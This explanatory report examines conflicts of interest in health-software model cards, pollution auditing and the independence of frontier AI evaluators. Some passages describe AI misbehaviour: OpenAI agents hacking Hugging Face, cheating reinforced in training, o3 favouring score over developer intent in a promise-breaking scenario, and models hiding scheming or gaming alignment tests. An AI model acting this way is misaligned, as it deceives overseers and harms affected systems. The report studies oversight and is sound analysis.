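| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, guesser not told | Adviser paid for high guesses, guesser told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |

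Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict suggested $4.00 more when the guesser knew about the conflict. Guessers became more sceptical, guessing an average of $6.02 below the advice instead of $3.35, but this extra discount of $2.67 was too small to cancel the extra exaggeration. After disclosure, guessers made larger errors and advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest may feel free to exaggerate, or may exaggerate to compensate because they expect listeners to discount their advice. Listeners also find it hard to ignore a number they have heard, even when they know it is unreliable.

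Students guessing at coins for small sums face a very different decision from a hospital buying software, and later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. A hospital committee reading a document decides more or less in private, so it may feel less of this pressure than a customer facing a salesperson.

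Disclosure can also change what advisers do. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided it if they would have to disclose it. Developers can't give up their interest in selling their own products, but they could turn down particular arrangements, such as the share of savings that Medicare pays the companies in its WISeR pilot. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could also punish the adviser.

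### Model cards in hospital records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all nonfederal general hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based doctors use certified products. The California Department of Justice (2026) cites these figures from an ONC report in a letter to the government.

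From January 2025, a certified record that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to offer its users a model card with 31 facts about the tool. The rule, known as HTI-1, applied to technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to predict, classify or recommend. C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) notes that "evidence-based" tools needed only 13 facts. According to Nonalgorithmic, the 31 facts included:

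- who built the tool and who paid for it
- which patients and uses it was for, and its known risks
- what data it learned from
- how the developer had validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

The card therefore disclosed both the evidence for a tool and some of the interests behind it. Developers could mark the external validation entries as unavailable, but buyers would see the gap. Nobody outside the company had to repeat its tests. A hospital with staff who knew how could compare the stated performance with its own patients' results.

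ONC promoted the cards at first. The month before the requirement began, its leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) told clinicians to ask their managers and developers to "show me the source attributes!", meaning the 31 facts. ONC had also estimated that the policy could save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone, because hospitals would choose models that caught more cases.

A year later it proposed to abolish the cards. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026 and ends the requirement on 28 December. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also ends developers' duties to manage the risks of their predictive tools and to keep the information up to date.

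### The government's reasons

In its proposal, ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, gave four practical reasons. The first is that most clinicians have neither the time nor the technical background to use the cards while treating patients. The office had seen no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at any of the 31 facts, or that the cards had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data.

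This is a serious objection, since a card can't correct a developer's bias if nobody reads it. But the statement about clinicians came from a letter by the developers' trade association, whose members would save money if the requirement ended. The proposal doesn't cite any count of how often people opened the cards, which developers and hospitals would have been best placed to produce. The office published its proposal on 29 December 2025, when the cards had been in use for less than a year. Published research would have had little time to appear, since the first test of Epic's second sepsis model across several centres took more than three years.

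The second reason is that the expected savings had not appeared. ONC said it had found no research showing that the cards helped hospitals evaluate AI or use it well. Neither the $3 billion forecast nor the lack of research after a year shows whether the policy was working.

Developers also complained that it was "simply unacceptable" for the rule to cover certified records but not the similar tools that many other technology companies sell to hospitals. ONC accepted that it lacked the legal power to treat similar products alike. The complaint is fair, although a hospital that receives a full card from one supplier can at least ask why another has nothing comparable.

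The last reason is that developers told the office the requirements were burdensome and held back innovation. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, adds that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give health care providers more choice. Hospitals benefit most from more choice when they can tell the products apart, and the cards were partly meant to help them do that.

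The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, most of which has nothing to do with AI. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. ONC had proposed removing 34, but after the public consultation it kept many of them, including basic privacy and security requirements. It didn't change its mind about the cards. The EHR Association (2026), the developers' trade body, said it was pleased that the final rule adopted some of its recommendations, but didn't mention the cards specifically.

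### Who the readers were

According to Nonalgorithmic, most commenters opposed removing the cards. Some argued that ONC had focused on the wrong readers, because the cards mattered most to the hospital staff who buy software, approve it and monitor its safety. One of these staff members can affect far more patients than a nurse on a ward. If a purchasing team rejects a poor sepsis model after reading its card, thousands of patients benefit even if no clinician opens it.

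ONC's remark about evidence covered administrators as well as doctors and nurses. But a buyer might have read the same facts in a document before the hospital installed the software, which would leave no trace in the record system. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happened, so the claim that purchasing teams used the cards also lacks direct evidence.

California's letter gives an example of a fault that buyers are better placed to notice than clinicians. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a program widely used to pick patients for extra care used past health costs to measure medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the program underestimated how ill they were. A doctor looking at one patient's score would probably not have noticed the problem. A buyer who read that the program predicted costs could have asked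 whether cost was a good measure of need, even if the predictions were accurate.

The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been asking hospitals about such tools since August 2022. Many said they relied on the supplier's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that suppliers kept important information secret. Some had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether bias remained. These answers show that hospitals depended heavily on suppliers' claims about their own products. But the inquiry began before the cards existed, and the letter doesn't show how many of those hospitals used the cards once they were available.

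The letter also cites a survey of more than 150 members of the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% rated transparency about AI as important. It reports that 36 health systems later used the coalition's own model cards, which is a stronger sign of demand because people can easily call transparency important in a survey and then not read the documents.

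Bonta urged the government to keep the cards. He wrote that if some providers had difficulty using them, that was a reason to consider revising them. He accepted that hospitals could do little with an inadequate or misleading card, and gave the example of a health care AI company that had settled with the Texas attorney general over false claims about its products. A longer card from such a company would have helped its customers only if somebody had checked the contents.

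He also argued that ONC had counted the burden on developers and ignored the burden on hospitals. Federal law requires health care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability. A developer can write down its model's inputs once for all its customers, while without a card each hospital has to find them out for itself. (Bonta enforces consumer law, and cards make his office's work easier, so he has an interest of his own here.)

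Physician and rural health groups also had concerns. The American College of Physicians (2026) called the breadth and pace of the whole proposal "overly aggressive" and said that changes to AI transparency standards directly affect how doctors make decisions. NRHA, an association of rural health providers, had supported the original rule partly because it made algorithms more transparent.

### Two assumptions about doctors

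Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC justified the final decision partly by leaving algorithm safety to the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. But the FDA doesn't review exempt decision-support software, so the antidiscrimination rule is now the main federal protection for those tools, though a model can miss two-thirds of sepsis cases without treating any group worse than another.

The exemption also depends on doctors being able to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA advises developers to explain that basis to doctors, but ONC, which is in the same department as the FDA, says most clinicians have no time or training to use much the same information. If ONC is right, doctors' review of exempt software gives patients less protection than the exemption relies on.

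The FDA could reply that it wants a short explanation of one recommendation, which is easier to use on a busy ward than a card with 31 entries. That may be true of the symptoms and test results behind the recommendation. It's less convincing for the details of how a developer validated its model, which a doctor can't assess from one patient and which are more useful to purchasing and safety teams.

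### What hospitals can still ask for

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the developer updates the model. A contract improves on the old rule because it lets the hospital make the developer pay if the stated performance is false. Large hospital groups may be able to insist on such terms, but a small rural hospital with one realistic supplier probably can't, and it is also less likely to have anyone who could check the figures.

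Hospitals also have a temporary advantage. Developers of certified records have had to compile these facts since January 2025, so a hospital considering a tool that was on the market in 2026 knows that its developer has most of them. If the developer now refuses to share them, the hospital has good reason to assume they are unfavorable. That inference will weaken as new products replace the current ones, because hospitals will again be unable to tell a developer hiding a bad result from one that never ran the test.

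## Are outside evaluators independent of the companies they check?

A hospital that can't check a developer's figures might rely on an outside evaluator to do it. The evaluator isn't selling the product, but it usually needs the developer's cooperation, which gives the developer several kinds of influence:

- It can choose the evaluator, and avoid one that criticised its last product.
- It can pay the evaluator, which may then hope for another contract.
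- It can grant or refuse access to the model, the records and the staff.
- It can set the scope, and leave out the questions it would least like to answer.
- It can review the report before publication and remove whatever it considers confidential.
- It can offer jobs to the people doing the evaluation.

An evaluator that knows a developer can go elsewhere may decide unclear cases in the developer's favour without being threatened or asked. Some of the strongest evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India.

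### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The regulator could penalise factories that broke the limits, so factories had a reason to prefer lenient auditors, and auditors risked losing customers if they were strict.

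The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 factories and chose about half of them at random to follow new rules for two years, while the rest carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

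- Each factory got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors reported many readings just below the limit, which suggests they had simply written down a passing figure.

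Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more honestly at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules and not from finding more honest auditors.

The factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face serious penalties.

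The particulate figures show how little a favourable report was worth under the old rules. Of every 100 factories, 41 met the limit and 59 broke it, but auditors reported only 7 violations. If those 7 reports were correct, auditors gave clean reports to 52 violators as well as to the 41 factories that complied. The chance that a factory with a clean report really complied was:

41 / (41 + 52) = 44%

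Someone who had never seen the report would have put the chance at 41%. If the new rules cut the 52 false passes by 80%, to about 10, the chance would rise to 41/51, or 80%. (The 80% reduction is an average over several pollutants, so the figure for particulates may differ.)

#### What carries over to AI

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors' honesty depended on who chose them, who paid them, and whether anyone repeated their measurements. The experiment changed all three together, so it can't show which mattered most. It suggests that asking who could stop hiring an AI evaluator is more useful than asking whether its staff have integrity.

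Factory audits in Gujarat also show the limits of rules like OpenAI's against tying an assessor's payment to the results. A factory there could influence its auditor without tying pay to results, because it could hire a different auditor the following year.

Hospital software is the closest match among the products in this field. Many hospitals could test a sepsis model on their own patients, so a regulator could pick a few hospitals at random for each product and pay them from a fee charged to all suppliers. Someone would first have to settle the definition of sepsis, because a model's measured accuracy depends so much on it.

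Assigning evaluators at random suits frontier models less well than it suits factory emissions. Experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model would help someone make a weapon, whereas particulates from a chimney are fairly easy to measure again. There are also few companies to check and few organisations able to check them. If only two evaluators can test for biological risks, random assignment can only choose between those two, and the developer will soon be dealing with both of them again.

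Repeat checks would be easier to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests, and the first would take more care if it knew this might happen. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

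Gujarat's factories also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could act on them. Honest reports on a frontier model will have less effect if the developer is free to ignore them.

### Who pays the evaluators of frontier models

The main evaluators have different rules about taking money from AI companies. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, has the strictest. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. But it accepts credits for using AI models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, used to run policy research at OpenAI.

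noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for its review of the incident. METR also has a sensible test for conflicts of interest among its staff, though it applies the test itself. Staff are to write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have materially less trust in the assessment.

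Apollo Research is more commercial. It has tested models for OpenAI, which offers to pay outside assessors, and it also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. A developer that was an important Watcher customer would have leverage over Apollo even if it paid nothing for the evaluation.

Transluce, another evaluator, gives the most detailed figures on its funding. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* lets it take money from developers, including fees for evaluations, if it discloses the payments. In 2025 it received no money from the companies themselves, but 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. When it last updated the policy, it had done no paid evaluations.

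Those donations came without restrictions, and no single donor necessarily has much influence. But Anthropic employees may own shares in the company, and a damaging evaluation could lower the value of those shares. An organisation that got nearly two-fifths of its income from people at two companies would have reason to consider how they might react. Transluce publishes the percentages, so readers can at least take this into account when they read its work on either company.

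None of these rules stops a developer from choosing its evaluator. Brundage has suggested a rule that those under audit "can pay but not select", or an industry-wide pool of money. Either would bring AI closer to the Gujarat experiment. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the Frontier Model Forum start such a pool with its founding members' money. This would be quick to set up, but the Forum belongs to the companies the evaluators would check. If it also decided which evaluators received grants, developers as a group would have much the same power to choose evaluators that each now has separately.

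The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. That would take the choice of evaluator away from developers, provided they didn't control the new body.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to define independence for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations. Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, in which Conrad Stosz of Transluce and colleagues set out a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to adopt it.

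AEF-1 covers the conditions for a single evaluation. The developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must publish a policy on conflicts of interest and disclose any conflicts relevant to the evaluation. It also needs enough access, computing power and time to do the work, and the freedom to choose its methods and present its results. At a minimum, it must be able to put its own questions to the model.

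The question became more urgent in September 2026, when the heads of several frontier companies called for *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In response, the Forum published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories. The letter addresses most of the ways a developer can influence its checker:

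| Source of influence | What the letter asks for |
|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Several evaluators in each company, free to publish their disagreements |
| Payment | No reward that depends on the findings, and no other significant business with the company |
| Access | The same as senior employees who do comparable work, except for customers' and other outsiders' data |
| Scope | Openness about the terms of the evaluation |
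| Review of the text | Evaluators keep editorial control, and companies have limited time to remove sensitive details |
| Retaliation | Protection from lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report |
| Jobs | Evaluators disclose and reduce conflicts of interest |

The companies would still choose the evaluators, though having several would make it harder for a developer to pick only lenient ones. The letter is also weaker on conflicts of interest involving jobs than on those involving money, which is one of the gaps critics have found in AEF-1.

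#### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

On 28 November 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a blog post about who funds the Forum's members. It traces money from wealthy investors in AI companies to charities and then to evaluators, and follows staff who have moved between all three. Many of the charities belong to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on dangers from AI. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if evaluators of oil companies had similar links to BP and Shell.

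The links are public and readers can check them, but the size and direction of any resulting bias are harder to know. A donor who owns shares in an AI company gains from a reassuring evaluation, while a donor who fears that AI could destroy humanity may be more impressed by an alarming one. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism.

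People involved in the project responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. This led to a second post on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which criticises the standard clause by clause. AEF-1's checklist covers whether the people doing an evaluation currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but doesn't specifically cover whether they left last month, recently worked as consultants or are discussing a job. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous four years as relevant.

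According to Bak-Coleman, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company, and the checklist still correctly recorded that nobody was working for both METR and Anthropic. Bak-Coleman also describes someone who left OpenAI for METR and contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI. The checklist for that report doesn't mention the earlier job.

Another objection is that AEF-1 explicitly forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling its evaluator but has no equally explicit rule about rivals, which might prefer a harsh report. In November OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show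 whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

The second post also argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about friends and relatives, doesn't require disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies, and can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access next time.

Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look. AEF-1 also includes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, which could well cover a pending job offer. Bak-Coleman cites disclosures in METR's own report for the job discussions, so METR disclosed more than the narrow question required. But under a general duty the evaluator decides what counts as a conflict, and people tend to judge their own conflicts leniently. It would be easy to add a specific question about the past four years, which evaluators would find hard to evade.

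Disclosure wouldn't help much with the fear of losing access, because every evaluator that hopes to test the next model has this conflict and would still have it after disclosing it. The Forum's letter asks for protection against retaliation, which comes closer to a remedy, but a company that doesn't invite an evaluator back can always give another reason.

The Forum's members also have an interest in the wording of AEF-1, because it determines whether they can call their work independent. They know the practical difficulties better than anyone, just as developers know their models best. But a standard from a body that doesn't do evaluations would be more convincing on the points where strict rules would make evaluators lose money or staff.

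### What evaluators may examine and publish

OpenAI's agreement with METR shows how much an outside review depends on its agreed scope. In August 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a review of the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and studied roughly 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. Its report was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own.

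The team was independent in many respects. It took no money for the work, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the report pointed out. But it had agreed the scope with OpenAI on 29 July, and the terms excluded how the behaviour "arose during training and how it could be addressed". Wijk and colleagues give the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only the last week of that period, on which the team did most of its work. The scope also excluded a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

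Customers can read an outside account of what the agents did. But to judge whether OpenAI's next model will behave the same way, they need to know what in the training produced the behaviour, and the main source for that is OpenAI. The company published its own analysis on the same day. It found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and wrote that "this behavior was subsequently reinforced". This damaging admission is credible, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI left out something worse, and the outside team had no mandate to find out.

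There were fair reasons for a narrow scope. Three people can't investigate everything in six days, and training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A wider review might have taken months, and customers wanted answers quickly. A developer could also agree to a second review later.

MINT Research describes a proposal from Apollo Research for outsiders to routinely examine how models are trained. Apollo fears that a model could show signs of scheming (secretly working against its developer) partway through training, and that further training might hide them before anyone tests the finished model. Outside assessors would test intermediate versions, then study the training data, and finally review how the company responded to each warning sign. In one experiment with OpenAI's o3, a late version chose what would score well over what its developer wanted in 87% of trials of a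 scenario about breaking a promise, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Apollo wants to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit if the proposal were adopted, but the experiment supports its point that the stage of training matters.

#### Redaction

Anthropic gave METR wider access for a different assessment, which measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR kept the right to tell readers that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

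Anthropic used its right to remove material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report opens by explaining that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and readers can't form their own view of it, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

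There is some reason to think outside evaluators are independent. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this disagreement even though Anthropic could edit the review and decide whether to invite METR back. A single case can't show how often METR holds back, but an evaluator that had lost its independence would probably have left the disagreement out.

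### How much an auditor takes on trust

Access and independence are separate matters, and the four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* measure only one of them. They describe how far an audit's conclusions depend on what the company has told the auditor. Brundage and colleagues number them AAL-1 to AAL-4:

- AAL-1 was the best existing practice in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about one particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
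- AAL-2 gives the auditor more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. It also takes in risks from the company as a whole. The paper wants the leading developers to reach this level soon.
- AAL-3 would take still less for granted. It isn't yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 isn't feasible yet either. At this level an auditor could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything that mattered.

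Practice has probably changed since January. For its November assessment, METR saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report and much other confidential data. That access seems closer to AAL-2, though the breadth of the assessment may not be.

The levels are useful because the word "audited" can mean many things. A customer who learns that a model passed an audit at AAL-1 knows that the company could have misled the auditor. Even honest findings go out of date, so the paper calls for each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An audit of Upstart's credit model on these terms would have expired when the company updated the model.

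A high level wouldn't prove that the auditor was impartial. An auditor with full access who strongly wanted to be hired again could see everything and still describe it favorably. The paper addresses this with separate rules on payment, disclosure and job changes, and both sets of rules would have to work.

### A test in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret from developers, who could otherwise train their next model to answer them well. But a developer can read any questions sent to a model through its ordinary service, and the alternative is for it to hand over the model itself, which developers almost never do. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to fully trust an evaluation unless both sides' secrets are protected.

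AVERI and Google tried out a solution in the summer of 2026. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper and older models, with unpublished questions from a set of safety tests called AILuminate. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced the pilot for Google DeepMind on 27 August. It relied on a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The process went roughly like this:

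1. Google and AVERI agreed on the programs that the enclave would run.
2. The hardware produced a certificate showing that it was running those programs and no others.
3. Google's model and AVERI's questions entered the enclave in encrypted form.
4. The model answered the questions inside the enclave.
5. AVERI alone decrypted the answers and graded them.

The first step was the hardest, because each side's programs also contained trade secrets. The engineers let each side hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts could call only functions from an approved list, none of which could send anything over the network. AVERI could then accept code it couldn't read, knowing the code couldn't leak AVERI's questions.

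The pilot fell short of this design. Rewriting the whole model to use approved functions was too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted some Google code that it could neither inspect nor restrict. Outsiders also can't rebuild Google's version of the operating system to confirm that it matches the published one. And Google's own services sign and check the certificate meant to show that Google hasn't tampered with anything, so AVERI still had to trust that the certificate was genuine.

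These gaps matter less in a first trial than they would in a test that decided whether a model could be sold. The computing cost was small, with encryption adding under 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. But the model tested fitted on a single chip, while the most capable models need many.

AVERI took no payment and gave Google its findings in a confidential report. The pilot showed that the method can largely work, but neither AVERI nor Google published a safety score, so customers learned nothing from the pilot about whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

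Hiding test questions from a developer removes one source of influence, because the developer can't train a model on a test it has never seen. The developer can still choose the evaluator and the model to be tested, and can keep an embarrassing score confidential if the contract allows.

### Access without good methods

An evaluator with full independence and access could still learn little if its tests can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face review, made this point a month later in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't yet make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score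 on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

An independent evaluator with a poor test can be less informative than an interested party with a good one. If an entirely honest evaluator's test passes 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones, the likelihood ratio from Goldman's argument is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. A pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by that ratio, which raises a reader's confidence from 50% to 54%. In the earlier example, whose numbers were also invented, an endorsement from a developer with a product to sell raised the same reader's confidence to 60%, because it depended more on the truth.

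Poor methods also make it easier for an interest to affect the result. An evaluator with ambiguous results can reach a convenient conclusion without writing anything false, while a technician who measures a chimney's emissions at twice the limit would have to lie to pass it. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading AI evaluations as scientists read each other's experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurements support.

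### Who is able to evaluate at all

Most of these arguments assume that an evaluator exists and has something to lose. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, start further back. Their November study holds that evaluators can depend on whoever supplies their computers, data and model access as much as on whoever made the model. They separate the power to design an evaluation from control of the *infrastructure* needed to run it, and combine the two:

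| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluator controls the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Others design the evaluation | The evaluator contributes data or tasks to someone else's project | The evaluator runs tests that others designed |
| The evaluator designs the evaluation | The evaluator has a plan but can't carry it out or keep it going alone | The evaluator can design and run its own tests, as far as its resources allow |

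One study assessed the independence of evaluators in twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and in three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed the work but didn't control the infrastructure were at most partially independent. In the joint exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, progressed from labelling data to writing tasks about fraud and phishing, and its staff are listed as co-authors of a report. There is no record of Kenya running a model itself.

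The study relies on published documents, so it could have missed work that nobody wrote up. Twelve projects are also too few to support precise comparisons. The pattern in the joint exercises is harder to explain by a shortage of money in Africa, because most of the other members came from rich countries and the same few institutes led each time.

Adan and colleagues' way of classifying resources also applies to the evaluators of frontier models. They count a charitable grant as the evaluator's own for as long as the funding lasts, but treat free credits from a technology company as only partly under the evaluator's control, since the company can withdraw them. On this view, AVERI's refusal of cash seems to protect its independence less fully, because it accepts credits from companies whose models it may want to test. METR designed its own analysis of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI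 owned the records and the building, so METR would have needed OpenAI's permission to repeat the work a month later and check its conclusions.

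## What audit laws, lawsuits and insurance can add

METR could study OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI gave it access. A law can require developers to give an auditor access every year, whether or not they liked the last report. Lawsuits and insurance instead make someone pay if a developer's assurances turn out to be wrong.

### Five schemes compared

Illinois has passed the first state law that requires independent audits of frontier developers, and Congress is considering a stricter scheme, the FRONTIER Act. Connecticut has authorised a pilot in which private bodies certify AI companies. California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act.

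| Scheme and status in December 2026 | Who is checked | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What is published | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: law, audits from January 2028 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developer | Developer | Summary and redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit: bill in Congress | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developer | Developer | Summary and redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
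| FRONTIER Act, licensed verification: same bill | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer | Summary and redacted report | Recommended corrections, or an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
| Connecticut pilot: law | Companies that take part | Company, from up to five approved bodies | Company | Evaluation of the pilot, due January 2029 | No certificate to use in court |
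| California SB 813: failed | Developers that opted in | Developer, from accredited bodies | Developer | Never took effect | No protection from lawsuits |
| EU Code of Practice: in use, voluntary | Signatories with the most capable models | Developer | Left to the developer | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | The European Commission can enforce the AI Act |

In every scheme in the table, the developer chooses its own checker, sometimes from an official list. The Institute for Law and AI considers this the key flaw in licensing private verifiers, and the same arrangement is how Gujarat's factories got so many false passes. The schemes differ more in what the checker must judge and in who sees the full report.

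### Illinois: auditing a company against its own promises

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets its danger thresholds, tests its models against them and chooses safeguards. Each year an auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and examines its internal controls. But the developer still sets the thresholds, so it could choose a lenient one, follow it and receive a clean audit.

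The state can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework. This makes a vague promise safer for the developer than a specific one, because a numerical threshold would be easier for the auditor to check and the state to enforce. The law partly counteracts this by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, so readers can see when a promise is weakened.

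The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the findings. The audit report must list the auditor's conflicts of interest. These rules would exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

Developers may also redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify what they remove. Under the text, state officials are also entitled to only the redacted version, so they may be unable to tell whether a developer has used a claim of secrecy to hide an embarrassing finding.

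The fines are small for companies of this size. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. Only the attorney general can sue under the law. A bad audit may therefore hurt a developer mainly by alarming its customers.

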